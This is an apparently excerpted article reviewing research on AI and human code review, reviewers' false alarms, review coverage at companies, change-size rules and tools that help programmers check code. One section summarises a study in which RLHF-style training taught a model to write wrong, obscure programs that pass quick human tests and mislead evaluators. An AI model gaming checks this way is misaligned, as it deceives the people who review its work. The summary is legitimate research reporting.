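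One task was to write a function that opens files only inside the folder `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path started with `/safedir`. CriticGPT flagged that files in a folder with a similar name, such as `/safedir_old`, would pass too.

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the planted bugs than contractors who reviewed the code. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each answer. On code with ChatGPT's own errors rather than planted ones, raters preferred the model's critique to the human one 63% of the time. McAleese and colleagues accept that some people could surely beat the models, and note that the contractors sometimes didn't know the library involved.

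The models invented bugs and raised trivial objections far more often than people did, and the critiques that caught the most bugs also tended to contain the most false claims. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and invented fewer. This supports combining the two, but the code consisted of short answers, and the critic had no other files to search. Today's AI reviewers use stronger models and have far more context, but they also review much larger changes.

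### Asking for explanations and fixes

In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) tested whether a model judges code more carefully when it has to justify its verdict. They used more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct program and a faulty one. Five models read the task and the code, without running anything, and decided whether the code met the requirement. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for an explanation and, if the answer was no, a fix.

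The table gives the share of correct programs that each model rejected on HumanEval, one of the three sets of tasks.

| Model | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 58.5% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 34.1% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 23.2% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 31.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 86.6% | 84.1% |

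Asking for an explanation alone made two of the five models slightly less likely to reject correct code, but all five rejected more correct code when they also had to offer a fix. The longer prompts helped GPT-4o catch only slightly more faulty programs. It accepted 2.4% of them with the simplest prompt and none with the longer ones. If it had the same error rates on the 1,000 changes above, GPT-4o would find 29 of the 30 defects and raise 254 false alarms with the simplest prompt. With the longest, it would find all 30 defects and raise 710 false alarms.

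Nearly half of the models' reasons for rejecting correct code were claims of a logic error, often made without naming an input on which the program would fail, and another 14% relied on a requirement that the task didn't contain. Even when GPT-4o was right to reject a program on HumanEval, its explanation identified the right kind of fault only 59% of the time, so an author who trusts the diagnosis may repair the wrong thing. GPT-4o also graded these explanations, which makes that figure less certain.

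Jin and Chen had more success by running the code. When a model rejects a program and proposes a fix, their filter runs the original and the fixed version on the same tests. If both pass and give the same outputs, the fix was unnecessary, and the filter overturns the rejection. The filter cut the average share of correct HumanEval programs that the five models rejected from 54.8% to 16.3%, but it also let through slightly more faulty programs. It used the benchmark's own tests, which largely determine whether a program is correct. A team reviewing a new feature seldom has tests that good, and a team that does has less need for the model's verdict.

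Some of the rejections may also have been reasonable. The request for letters joined by an underscore, for example, can be read in several ways, and a model that uses a different reading from the benchmark's will reject the benchmark's answer. Newer models have surpassed all five, and current reviewers can usually run code, so their error rates are probably lower. The study is still a good reason to test a review prompt on correct code as well as faulty code before relying on it.

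### People who start from a model's review

A model's comments usually go to a person, and may change how that person reviews the code. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 professional developers review small Python and Java programs in which the team had planted quality problems. Some were logic errors, but most involved problems like duplicated code or misleading documentation. The developers worked without help, started from a review by GPT-4, or started from a review that listed every planted problem. The team wrote the last kind of review by hand but presented it as a model's work.

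| | No help | GPT-4's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted problems reported (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| All problems reported (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines commented on, all reviewers | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Time per review (mean) | 42 min | 56 min | 57 min |

Developers kept 89% of the problems GPT-4 had raised, and they wrote longer reviews but found no more of the planted problems. GPT-4's reviews already contained 42% of these on average, and developers using them found 50%. The combined figure would have been about 71% if a developer who finds 50% alone had searched just as hard and missed problems independently of GPT-4.

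This is more likely to be because GPT-4's review narrowed the developers' attention than because people and GPT-4 can find exactly the same problems. People working alone commented on different parts of the code from one another, whereas those who began with GPT-4's review mostly stayed on the lines it had marked. One program used base 8 instead of base 16 to convert numbers to hexadecimal. GPT-4 missed this serious bug, and a reader who only checks GPT-4's comments has little reason to look there.

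The differences in time could be due to chance, and Tufano and colleagues warn that 24 reviews per condition may be too few to detect real effects. Still, nothing in the results suggests that the reviews saved time. Even with a complete and correct list, developers had to read each comment and check it against the code. Their confidence in their reviews barely differed between the three conditions.

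Tufano and colleagues recommend reading the code before opening the model's review. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) gives another reason to keep the two readings separate. It found little overlap between the improvements that human reviewers and ChatGPT recommended, and concludes that ChatGPT suits the role of an additional reviewer. It also predicts that reviews will take longer with ChatGPT in this role, because people have to check its comments. A team that reads all the code first and then checks the model's comments may find more defects, but it loses the time savings that advocates hoped for.

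### What happened on GitHub

GitHub added an AI reviewer to its Copilot product in February 2025. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, compared 689 maintainers (the people who run a project and decide what to merge) whose projects adopted it with 1,902 whose projects didn't. After adoption, maintainers handled about 10% more changes, with about 14% more comments on each, so the tool didn't lighten their load. Compared with the other group, people submitted more changes at first and fewer later, while changes from automated accounts kept rising.

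Copilot's reviews sped up merging only slightly for human authors. At any given moment, maintainers were 4.2% more likely to merge an open change from a human account if Copilot had reviewed it. For changes from automated accounts, they were 21.5% less likely to do so. Most of those accounts belong to simple rule-based programs that do routine jobs, and AI agents produced only 1.7% of all the changes, so the second figure is weak evidence about code from coding agents. The benefit was also smaller for larger changes, where reviewers most need help.

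These comparisons don't show that Copilot caused the difference in speed. Someone usually has to request a Copilot review, and people may request one for changes that were easier to merge anyway. Xu and colleagues also didn't count defects. A change may merge sooner because the reviewer found a problem early, or because the maintainer read it less carefully after seeing that a tool had already reviewed it.

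### The companies' own figures

Anthropic and OpenAI report much better results, but these come from their own engineers and concern products the companies sell. The share of Anthropic's changes that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it adopted its reviewer. The tool found something in 84% of changes over 1,000 lines, averaging 7.5 findings, and in 31% of changes under 50 lines. Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. InfoQ (2026) repeated these figures in April.

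The last figure doesn't quite show a precision above 99%, because an engineer may ignore a useless comment without marking it as incorrect. Google would count that comment as an effective false positive, since nobody acted on it.

OpenAI's figures are closer to what Google measures. Trębacz (2025) said in a talk that the company's model reviews every internal change and that more than 80% of developers' reactions are positive. According to ZenML's summary, developers changed their code in response to 52.7% of the model's comments. Nearly half of the comments led to no edit, far more than Google tolerates from a new static check. The comparison is a little unfair, since a developer may agree with a comment but put off the work, or may misjudge the comment. Trębacz recalls taking an hour to see that a comment she had thought wrong was correct.

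### Comments acted on and defects prevented

An edit after a comment doesn't mean that the comment prevented a defect. The author may add a check for a value that can never occur, which satisfies the reviewer but prevents no defect. The author may also make a repair that doesn't work, as GPT-4o did with the SQLite query. And if an existing test would have caught the fault before the merge anyway, the comment only saved some time.

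Anthropic describes one likely success, in which the tool warned that a routine-looking one-line change to a live service would break the service's authentication. The engineer fixed the change before merging it and said afterwards that they wouldn't have caught the problem alone. Sellers tend to pick their best examples, so this case can show that the tool sometimes prevents serious defects, but not how often.

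Recall is even harder to judge from these figures, because a defect that the reviewer misses leaves no comment to count. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* says the company tracks reactions and whether authors resolve flagged issues before merging, but neither measure can reveal a miss. GitHub also tests its reviewer on code with known problems, which can reveal misses, at least for those kinds of problems. A team could do the same by planting defects in copies of its own past changes. It could also trace each failure in production back to the change that caused it and check whether the reviewer had commented. To learn how many defects the reviewer prevents, the team would have to skip its review for a random share of changes and compare the defects that escape from each group.

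### A reviewer from the same family

Trębacz explained in her talk that OpenAI's code generator and reviewer are part of the same Codex model. If a model reads "before discounts" as "after discounts" when it writes the fee code, it may make the same mistake when it reviews the code. The reviewer would then wrongly conclude that the code matches the request. The confirmation step wouldn't help, because the model would predict that the trial order includes the fee. Tests written by the same model carry a similar risk.

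AI reviewers don't seem to be more lenient with code from their own product family, at least judging by the number of comments they leave. Daniel Vaughan (2026), a blogger summarising an analysis of 248,641 changes on GitHub, reports that they comment significantly more on such code than on other code. But a reviewer can leave ten comments about style and miss a serious fault, so the count can't show whether it shares the blind spots of the model that wrote the code.

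A team can use another company's model as the reviewer, though both models may still misread the same ambiguous sentence. Whichever model it uses, the team should give the reviewer the owner's original request, not only the coding agent's summary. If the agent misread the request and wrote in its summary that the fee depends on the amount after discounts, even a perfect reviewer with only that summary would approve the code.

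## Do people find subtle defects by reading, and do small changes help?

AI reviewers such as Anthropic's leave the decision to merge to people, and advocates of close reading want those people to read the code themselves. They expect that people will notice faults that tests and tools miss if the change is small and they have enough time. Researchers have tested parts of this claim by giving people faulty programs to judge and by counting how many changes get any review.

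### Ten minutes with a wrong program

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues asked ten computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience to judge programs that a language model had written for hard algorithmic problems. The students had ten minutes per program and could read the code, run it and write tests. A verdict given with full confidence earned $9 if correct and $1 if wrong. The researchers compared the verdicts with the results of the benchmark's own tests, about 34 for each problem.

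The students reviewed programs from two versions of the model without knowing which version had written each one. One was the original, and the other had been trained further with rewards for code that people would probably approve. This training barely improved the model's ability to solve the problems, but the students approved 47.9% of the trained version's wrong programs, compared with 29.6% of the original's. Counting rejections of correct programs as mistakes too, the students misjudged 31.3% of the original version's programs and 45.7% of the trained version's, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

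Developers often train models on human verdicts, but Wen and colleagues didn't have enough verdicts on code. Instead, they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because people in a pilot study had checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests. The first version of `is_joined_pair` would have earned a reward like this, since it handles "aa_bb" and the empty string correctly.

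This training made the model good at writing wrong programs that survive a quick check. Some passed all of the three to five tests that a student wrote, whereas the original version's wrong programs usually failed the first. The trained version's wrong programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer helper functions, the small named pieces programmers divide a task into. Students who couldn't follow the logic had to rely on their tests, which the model had in effect learned to pass. They put no less effort into checking the trained version's programs, spending an average of 558 seconds on each, compared with 540 for the original's, and writing slightly more tests.

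The study had only ten students, and newer models have long surpassed the one they judged, DeepSeek-Coder-7B. Nine of the ten made more mistakes with the trained version, a result that is only just statistically significant. When the researchers rewarded the model for correctness instead, its wrong answers misled people far less often.

The 29.6%, however, is unrelated to the extra training, and it may make human reviewers look better than they are. A student could reject a wrong program without finding its fault. The students also had good reason to expect wrong programs, while a reviewer at work has less reason to be suspicious because only a few changes in a hundred may contain a subtle defect.

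Professionals also missed many faults that researchers had planted. In an experiment by Tufano and colleagues, developers working without help typically reported only half the planted problems, though most of those weren't logic errors. Contractors hired by McAleese and colleagues caught far fewer planted bugs than the models did.

These experiments gave readers little chance to use their supposed main strength, knowledge of the customers and the rest of the codebase, because the code was short and largely self-contained. The handling-fee fault, where the code is wrong only because of what another file puts into `subtotal`, could hardly occur in an algorithmic problem. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about reviewers who know the system well. They are better evidence about reviewers who have only the code and description of an unfamiliar change, as is common when reviewing an agent's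 work.

### One company that doubled its output

Even skilled reviewers can't find defects in changes they never open. A study by He and colleagues covers 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026 at a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of merged changes per engineer within a year. The company set no limit on what they could spend on AI tools. By April 2026, it had reached its target and labelled about 90% of its changes as AI-written.

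Because changes grew 3.1 times and the pool of reviewers only 1.5 times, each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company made up the difference mostly with AI reviewers:

| Share of changes with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a person | About 39% | About 21% |
| A person's approval without a comment | About 50% | About 50% |
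| An AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The shares alone give a poor idea of what happened because the total number of changes tripled. For every 100 changes the team produced at the start, it later produced about 310. The number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99, roughly nine times as many, while the number with a written human comment rose only from 39 to about 65. The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled.

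The company's records don't show whether a reviewer who approved a change without comment read it carefully and found nothing, or didn't read it at all. But reviewers who took on twice as many changes probably didn't read each one as closely as before.

Reviewers seem to have cut back on reviewing all code, whether or not it was AI-written, which suggests a shortage of time rather than trust in the agents. He and colleagues compared AI-labelled changes with other changes by the same author in the same month, and adjusted for size. After the target was announced, the two kinds were equally likely to receive a human review. The AI-labelled changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to the merge. Some of the decline in human review was also deliberate, because late in the period the company began to let some changes through after an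 AI review and an automatic approval.

The company was enthusiastic and had an unlimited tool budget and a public target, so its numbers are probably near the extreme. They are useful mainly as an example of what can happen when output grows much faster than the number of people who can check it.

### Steady reverts and hidden defects

A revert is a change that undoes an earlier one, usually because the earlier one broke something. At this company, reverts fell slightly as a share of all changes as human review declined. If reviewers had been stopping many serious faults, we would expect reverts to have become more common. He and colleagues count this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, which seems fair, but it doesn't show that the rate of defects stayed the same.

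A faulty change gets reverted only if someone notices the fault. The shop's faulty fee overcharges some customers by $3, and the owner may not hear about it for months. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 changes break something obvious and get reverted, and that another 30 contain a subtle defect nobody has noticed. If weaker review raised the 30 to 60, the revert rate would still be 2%.

Teams can also repair a fault with a new change and leave the old one in place. Bug-fix changes per developer rose 2.6 times at the company, while changes of all kinds rose 1.8 times. Agents may have made it easy to fix old bugs, or they may have introduced new ones, and He and colleagues can't tell which without the company's bug reports. They did find that in the one or two weeks after an AI-labelled change merged, its developer was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than a new feature.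 This check would miss a fix by a colleague, or one that came a month later.

Reverts per developer grew 1.4 times, but the number of changes grew faster, so the share of changes reverted fell. The lower share looks like an improvement even though the number of failures rose.

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, looked more directly for defects. They compared how often edits that introduced bugs appeared in 2,275 merged changes by agents and 2,275 by people, all from popular Python projects. The agents' changes did about as well as the human ones or slightly better, and most of the differences could be due to chance. But agents mostly received repetitive, well-defined tasks, which are easier to get right. The data also end in November 2025, about a year after the first of the agents appeared, which left little time to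 find faults that are slow to show. Like counting reverts, this kind of analysis also misses bugs that nobody has found.

### Other companies

Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard University studied more than 700 software companies between 2021 and March 2026 and compared each company's records before and after it adopted coding agents. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that the average time to merge a change rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days. Comments per change rose by 35%, and the share of employees who review code rose by 14%. According to Infobae's *Aumenta el reemplazo de programadores y desarrolladores de software por agentes* (2026), the share of changes that human reviewers sent back for corrections nearly doubled.

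The difference in volume probably explains much of why scrutiny increased here but fell in the study by He and colleagues. Changes rose by 23% at the companies Chen and Stratton studied and by 210% at the company with the target. If 14% more people review 23% more changes, each reviewer has about 8% more to handle. A team can absorb that by letting changes wait a little longer, but it can't absorb a doubling in the same way.

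Some of the additional comments may not be from people either. UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases* reports that AI tools left 23.3% of all review comments. If the 35% rise includes those comments, and AI tools left almost none before, the number of comments by people per change rose by only about 4%.

The near-doubling of requested corrections is more encouraging for advocates of human review, because it means reviewers were objecting to something in the code. But they may have objected to confusing names as often as to wrong results. Agents may also have sent them worse code, in which case reviewers could have caught more faults than before and still let more through. Commenting on a preliminary version of the study, Jellyfish, the analytics company that supplied the data, wrote that code quality didn't seem to be suffering.

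Other figures come from companies that sell tools for measuring programmers' work. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites one of them, Faros AI, which compared each customer's periods of lowest and highest AI use and found 31.3% more changes merged without review. If that figure is an increase in the number of unreviewed changes, and the total number of changes grew by the same percentage, the unreviewed share did not change.

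### How often nobody looks, on GitHub

Studies of public projects differ widely on what share of agent changes get no human review. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a figure of 61.4% from Duma and colleagues. Agarwal and colleagues found a similar share at first, but it then fell steeply.

| Study | Changes counted | Period | No human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duma and colleagues | Agents' changes on GitHub | 2025 | 61.4% |
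| Agarwal and colleagues | Agents' merged changes on GitHub | Mid-2025 | Over 50% |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Agents' merged changes on GitHub | Early 2026 | Near 14% |
| He and colleagues | All changes at one company | April 2026 | 32% |

Much of the disagreement arises because the studies cover different dates. The two GitHub studies' results for 2025 are fairly close. By early 2026, maintainers in the projects that Agarwal and colleagues followed were reviewing agents' changes about as often as human changes, about 14% of which had gone unreviewed throughout.

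Results also depend on whether a study counts every change or only merged ones. An ignored change has no human review, but it does no harm to the codebase. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (2026) examined 3,109 changes. Of those reviewed only by AI tools, 45% were merged and 35% were abandoned, compared with 68% and 22% of those reviewed only by people. So a missing human review often means that nobody wanted the change, and a figure for all changes will overstate how much unread code reaches users.

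Studies also differ on whether to count a reading by the person who asked the agent for the code. Agarwal and colleagues report that only that person examined 40.1% of agents' changes, while no one beyond the author's side examined 21.5% of human changes. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) describes research in which people often steered the agent instead of reviewing its code independently. The person who asked for the code may also have read it closely in her own editor before opening the pull request, which GitHub doesn't record.

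Finally, the choice of projects affects the result. A one-person project has no second reader, so a sample with many of them will contain many unreviewed changes. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues kept only projects that more than 100 GitHub users had starred, which removes most experiments and hobby projects. Some professional teams have also given up pull requests. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* describes Delta, a tool from the software company Zed, whose developers write and review code inside conversations with agents. By mid-September 2026, 33 people had made 570 changes to Delta itself without a pull request. The samples miss projects like this, and if developers on those projects read the least code, the remaining projects will make programmers look more careful than they generally are.

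A project can have someone review every change even as each review becomes briefer, so the rise in coverage doesn't guarantee closer reading. Agarwal and colleagues cite work by Yu and colleagues, who found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that leading open-source AI projects now produce more code and receive fewer human review comments per line. By contrast, *Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human code.

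Comments and review rounds are at best indirect signs that somebody understood a change. Bodkin and colleagues propose measuring understanding directly, by having an independent auditor pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI. If they couldn't, work on it would stop until they could. A team could do a smaller version of this by picking a few changes each month that were approved without comment and asking the reviewers to explain what the changes do.

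### Where the 400-line rule comes from

If people have less time for each change, smaller changes might help them use it well. A common rule is that nobody should review more than about 400 lines at once. It comes from a study of code reviews at Cisco by SmartBear, a company that sells code-review software. Reviewers logged fewer defects per 1,000 lines (a lower defect density) in large reviews than in small ones. SmartBear concluded that people become less effective when they have too much to read.

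Defect density is the number of defects reviewers find per line of code. It differs from the share of defects they find, which nobody could calculate because nobody knew how many defects the code contained. In a hypothetical case, a reviewer finds two of the three defects in a 100-line change and four of the five in a 1,000-line change that is mostly a rename. She finds a larger share of the defects in the larger change, but the density is five times higher in the smaller one.

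| | 100-line change | 1,000-line change |
|---|---|---|
| Defects present | 3 | 5 |
| Defects found | 2 | 4 |
| Found per 1,000 lines | 20 | 4 |
| Share found | 67% | 80% |

By SmartBear's measure, she did five times worse on the large change, although she caught a larger share of its defects.

The Cisco reviews were also everyday work, in which programmers chose how large to make each change. Small changes tend to be simpler, and careful programmers may be more likely to write them. If reviewers do better on small changes, either could be the reason, and splitting a complicated change into pieces would not make the task simpler or the programmer more careful. The bias could also run the other way, because programmers often make tiny edits to delicate code, where a single wrong character is hard to see, while a long change may be mostly repetitive lines that are easy to check. Agarwal and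 colleagues cite earlier research that links a change's size, and the number of places it touches, to reviewers' workload and the defects they find, but such an association can't separate the effect of size from the effect of whatever comes with it.

It is still plausible that splitting long changes helps somewhat, because a reader of a long change has to remember more and gets tired. In the 900-line change to the shop's code, the reviewer had got into the habit of skimming after hundreds of harmless edits, just before the line that mattered. But these reasons don't support a limit of 400 lines in particular, and a limit on length alone wouldn't prevent a 300-line change from mixing unrelated edits.

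### What has happened to the size of changes

At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median change grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share of changes with ten lines or fewer fell by nine percentage points. After the target, the median was 66 lines for AI-labelled changes and 41 for the rest. The growth reassured He and colleagues that engineers were not inflating their numbers, which they would have done by splitting their work into smaller changes.

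These figures suggest that a size limit won't be enough to keep human review effective. A 61-line change is well within every limit that Google, Chromium or SmartBear recommends, but the share of changes with a written human comment still fell by almost half. Most of these changes were already short enough to read in one sitting, but reviewers had too many of them.

Medians can hide a minority of huge changes. ETN's *Tekoäly kirjoittaa koodia nopeammin kuin ihminen ehtii tarkastaa* reports figures from LinearB, another company that measures programmers' output, based on 2.7 million changes at 253 organisations. Among large changes, those written with AI were 2.6 times as big as those written without it, and agents' changes waited more than five times as long for a review as other changes. Size may be one cause of the wait. LinearB also blames the lack of an owner, since an agent's change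 may have nobody to chase reviewers and answer their questions.

By contrast, *Who Finishes the Job?* cites a study that found agents' changes on GitHub were smaller and more localised than human ones. Much of the difference is probably due to the tasks. Agents on public projects have often been given narrow jobs, whereas engineers at the company with the target used AI for new features and bug fixes, both of which grew faster than the company's total output. Whether agents write larger changes than people therefore depends on what they are asked to do, and a team that wants small changes can ask for them.

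### An experiment on whole and split changes

To isolate the effect of a change's size, researchers need to keep the code the same and vary only how they present it. They could collect real changes of about 900 lines written by agents and plant the same subtle defects in two copies of each. They would leave one copy whole and split the other into a stack of three smaller changes, each of which works when merged. They would then randomly assign which copy a developer reviews.

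In at least one version of the experiment, both groups should have the same total time, because people who open three separate changes may spend longer on them. Some defects should be within one piece and others should involve two, as the misleading name `subtotal` did, because splitting may expose the first kind and hide the second. Some stacks should go to one reader and others to three, because many teams would give the pieces to different people. The researchers should also include changes without defects to count false alarms, and credit reviewers only if they can say where a defect is and which input reveals it.

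Such an experiment would have to be fairly large. Suppose reviewers find 40% of the defects in whole changes and 50% in split ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of chances to find a defect in each group has to be about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.4 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 − 0.4)² ≈ 384.

If each developer reviews code with eight planted defects, that comes to 48 developers per group. In practice the study would need more, because one person's eight results tend to be similar. Wen and colleagues had ten evaluators, and Tufano and colleagues had 29 developers across three conditions.

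People who know they are in an experiment also look harder for faults than they normally would. A company could avoid this by planting defects in its normal flow of changes, with its developers' general consent and an automatic block on merging the planted code. It could then test whether splitting a change still helps a reviewer who has twenty others waiting. If the advantage of splitting disappears once both groups have equal time, the benefit comes from the extra time, and a team could get it by allowing more time for large changes.

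## Do tools that run or mark code help programmers judge it?

A tool that makes each check quicker could also help a reviewer who is short of time. To discover that the faulty `is_joined_pair` accepts "aa_bb_cc", a programmer has to think of that string, run the function on it and notice that the answer is wrong. Some tools suggest such inputs. Others show a program's values as it runs, or mark the characters most likely to need a change.

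Some evidence suggests that people check more when checking is easier. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises five experiments that treat overreliance as the result of weighing the effort of checking against its benefits. People engaged more when an AI system's answer took less effort to verify, or when more was at stake. Easier checks could also reduce underreliance, which means rejecting or giving up on a model's output when it is right.

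### Approving tests before reading the code

In 2024, Fakhoury and colleagues described TiCoder, which has the programmer check tests before she sees any code. A model generates several versions of the function she wants, along with some tests, and the tool runs every test on every version. It then shows her one of the tests, and she says whether it matches her intention. The tool discards the versions that are inconsistent with her answer and may show her another test. She ends up with a shorter list of programs and a set of tests she has approved.

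People will answer only a few questions, so the tool has to choose them well. It scores each test by counting how many versions of the code pass and how many fail, then dividing the smaller number by the larger. The user is then asked about the test with the highest score. Suppose a model has written five versions of `is_joined_pair`. Version A is right, B accepts two or more groups, C accepts one or more, D allows capitals in the first group, and E allows an empty first group.

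| Proposed test | Pass | Fail | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "aa_bb" gives true | A, B, C, D, E | None | 0 ÷ 5 = 0 |
| "aa_bb_cc" gives true | B, C | A, D, E | 2 ÷ 3 = 0.67 |
| "Aa_bb" gives true | D | A, B, C, E | 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 |
| "_bb" gives true | E | A, B, C, D | 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 |

The tool first asks about "aa_bb_cc", because either answer eliminates at least two versions. The programmer says no, which eliminates B and C. Among the remaining three versions, the tests for "Aa_bb" and "_bb" each score 0.5, and two more answers leave only A.

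The rule can miss a mistake that all the versions share. If all five versions accepted extra groups, the test for "aa_bb_cc" would score 0 and the tool would not ask about it. The tool can also waste a question, because versions that crash on a test count as neither passing nor failing. In one exercise, the top-scoring test used an empty list, on which 8 versions passed, 11 failed and 61 crashed. The benchmark's own solution crashed too, so the only correct reply was that the function has no defined answer for an empty list, and that reply discards no versions.

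Fakhoury and colleagues tried the method with 15 Microsoft staff and PhD students. Each did three short Python tasks, one of them almost identical to `is_joined_pair`, with up to 15 minutes per task. Every task came with five versions of the function, one correct and four with real mistakes made by GPT-3.5, which newer models have long surpassed. Participants had to decide whether any version was correct and, if so, which one. They did one task unaided. In another, they approved or rejected two tests before seeing the code. In the remaining task, they supplied the correct output for two inputs.

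Participants judged correctly 40% of the time unaided, 84% when approving tests and 64% when supplying outputs. Only the difference between 40% and 84% was statistically significant. Fifteen judgements can't produce exactly 84% or 64%, so these may be estimates from the statistical model. On the underscore task, three unaided participants each picked a different wrong version. One ran nothing, and the other two wrote tests but did not try an input that exposed the fault.

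### How one wrong answer removes the right program

Supplying the correct output is harder than recognising it. In one task, the code had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed answer approved it, but half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3. For those who wrote 3, the tool discarded every version of the code that returned 0, including the right one, before they had seen any of it. No correct version remained, and the best they could do was report that. Fakhoury and colleagues conclude that people must be able to skip a question when they are unsure.

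A person who approves tests can make the same kind of mistake if the proposed answer is wrong but plausible. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 Python programmers to judge model-written assertions, which are statements in code about what must be true. The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both. An assertion can describe a whole class of inputs, so it is probably harder to judge than a single example. Although everyone in the TiCoder study who saw a wrong test for the underscore task rejected it, a programmer's approval does not guarantee that a test is right.

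It is also hard to tell why approving tests helped so much. Anyone who answered both questions correctly had only three or four versions left to judge. A random guess would be right 20% of the time with five versions and 25% to 33% of the time with the shorter list. The researchers had also selected tests that were sure to catch at least one wrong version, which a real tool can't be guaranteed to do. A study could separate the effect of the shorter list from that of the questions by giving another group the shorter list without the questions.

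Fakhoury and colleagues also ran the method on larger sets of exercises with a simulated user who always answered correctly. On MBPP, the share of problems for which GPT-4-turbo's top-ranked program was right rose from 69.8% to 80.7% after one question and 83.1% after five. Because real users make mistakes, the researchers treat these gains as an upper bound.

### Watching the values as code runs

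An ordinary editor shows only a program's text, so the programmer has to run the program or add print statements to see what it does. A live programming editor displays each variable's value beside the line that sets it and updates the value after every edit. If a program wrongly subtracted coupons from `order.subtotal`, the editor would show 45 for an order with $60 of goods and a $15 coupon, and a reviewer who expected 60 would have a good chance of spotting the fault. The value would look normal for an order without a coupon.

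Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming*, tested a live programming editor on 17 people, 15 of them students. Eight had the live display, and nine had a button to run the code and an ordinary output window. Everyone had ten minutes for each of two tasks, with five AI suggestions to choose from. One task was to find the most common pair of letters in a string, breaking ties alphabetically. None of the suggestions did this correctly. The other was to fill gaps in a table about dogs and compute some statistics, and two suggestions were correct.

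The researchers counted it as overreliance when someone submitted a wrong program without noticing the error. They counted it as underreliance when someone ran out of time before reaching a judgment on the suggestions. This second measure is loose because a slow reader may still trust the model. People who found the error but had no time to fix it counted as successful.

Three people overrelied on the letter-pair suggestions and three underrelied on the dog suggestions, all in the group without the live display. Neither task gives a significant result, because three failures spread at random among 17 people would all land in the same group about 21% of the time. One person failed both tasks, so five of the nine people without the display failed at least once, compared with none of the eight with it. A split that uneven would occur by chance only about 3% of the time, but this comparison was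 made after the fact and combines two kinds of failure.

How people found the fault is better evidence that the display helped. The sample string contained a tie that was hard to see from the final answer alone. Five of the eight people with the display noticed it by looking at intermediate values, compared with one person in the other group. Of the three people with the display who missed it, one never ran the code, and the other two each ran a single suggestion once. One of those two also relied on an incorrect comment that the code broke ties alphabetically.

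People with the display also spent less of their time reading the suggestions (14%, compared with 30% without it, in the dog task). Reading less suited the dog task, where the code only had to work on one table. In the letter-pair task, people also wanted short, readable code, which a display of values can't help them judge.

### Marking the doubtful parts

Highlighting is meant to save time by showing people where to look. A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, so a tool can mark the tokens with low probabilities. But an unlikely token is often a good one. When a model names a new variable, dozens of names may be suitable, so whichever it picks will have a low probability. A model can also assign a high probability to a mistake, which the tool would then leave unmarked.

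In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared marking unlikely tokens with marking tokens that a programmer would probably edit. To find the likely edits, they had six programmers correct each piece of code beforehand and marked every token that at least four of them changed. They then gave 30 other programmers at a large technology company three short Python tasks, each with faulty code from Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. Each person did one task with no marks, one with unlikely tokens marked and one with likely edits marked.

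One program converted numbers to base 7 but added an extra zero to every result. Highlighting likely edits marked only that zero, while highlighting unlikely tokens marked correct words such as `if` and `return`.

Participants took an average of 8.6 minutes with likely edits marked, 9.3 with no marks, and 9.6 with unlikely tokens marked. Only the difference between the two kinds of marks was significant. A ten-minute limit narrowed the differences between these averages; 70% of people reached it with no marks and 44% with likely edits marked. Participants' programs passed 50% of the tests with likely edits marked, 38% with no marks, and 30% with unlikely tokens marked, but these differences could be due to chance.

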